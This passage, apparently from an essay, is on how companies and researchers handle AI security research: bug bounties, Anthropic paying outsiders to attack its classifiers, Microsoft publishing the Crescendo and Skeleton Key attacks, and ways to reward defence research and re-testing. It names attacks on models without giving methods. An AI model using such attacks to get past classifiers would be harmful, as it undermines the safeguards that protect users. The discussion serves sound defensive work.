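Companies learn about many weaknesses from outsiders, and some pay for the information. Google runs a programme that rewards people who report AI vulnerabilities. Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers, and has redesigned the classifiers to stop attacks that got past the earlier version.

A reward for reporting a vulnerability is of little use unless someone acts on the report. In a statement quoted in *Unmitigated?*, Microsoft says it assigns reported vulnerabilities to a product team if they meet its "triage bar", so the company decides what counts as a vulnerability. It also says it may publish details of new attacks, as it did with Crescendo and Skeleton Key. Publication matters more for models than for most software, because an attack on one company's model may also work on another's.

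Testers also need permission. Because their inputs look like an attacker's, the bans that make attacks unprofitable can shut out testers too, and a tester who breaks a service's terms may fear legal action. Apruzzese and colleagues propose bounty programmes with clear rules on how researchers may interact with a system, and company staff to handle researchers' requests. If a company can't release a system, they suggest it publish an outline of the system's parts, as Facebook did for their study.

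### Rewarding defence research

Zhang leaves open how the field should reward defence research, but some possible remedies have already been tried. Reviewers' demands made adaptive tests routine, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that the results were still unreliable.

Shared tests helped more, but only when someone had the job of running them. RobustML relied on volunteers and did not succeed, while RobustBench, whose organisers run the tests themselves, did. This suggests that funders should pay for re-testing rather than hope researchers will do it for credit.

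Releasing code makes re-testing much easier, but only 51% of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed released theirs. They suspect that researchers withhold code because they fear criticism, and recommend a "just culture", an idea also used in health care, in which people learn from mistakes instead of looking for someone to blame. Released code also helps others catch mistakes made by those who test defences. Other researchers found flaws in the evaluation platform DeepSec, for example, partly because its code was public.

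Venues for negative results might help researchers avoid repeating each other's failed defences. Researchers who break someone else's defence can publish the result at a leading conference, but they gain little from discovering that their own doesn't work. Apruzzese and colleagues also value reports of failed attacks, because weak attackers are more common than all-knowing ones. It is unclear whether such venues would change what researchers choose to work on, since a failed defence would probably still earn less credit than a successful attack.

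Reviewers could also give credit to defences that increase the effort or resources an attack requires. Although 57% of the 88 papers measured some kind of resource used in an attack, they often ignored human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating that effort from the time it takes to write an attack's code. Under the usual measure, a defence that every attack eventually breaks has a robust accuracy of zero, even if breaking it takes a specialist a month instead of an hour. A company whose attackers are mostly spammers might still find that defence worth using.
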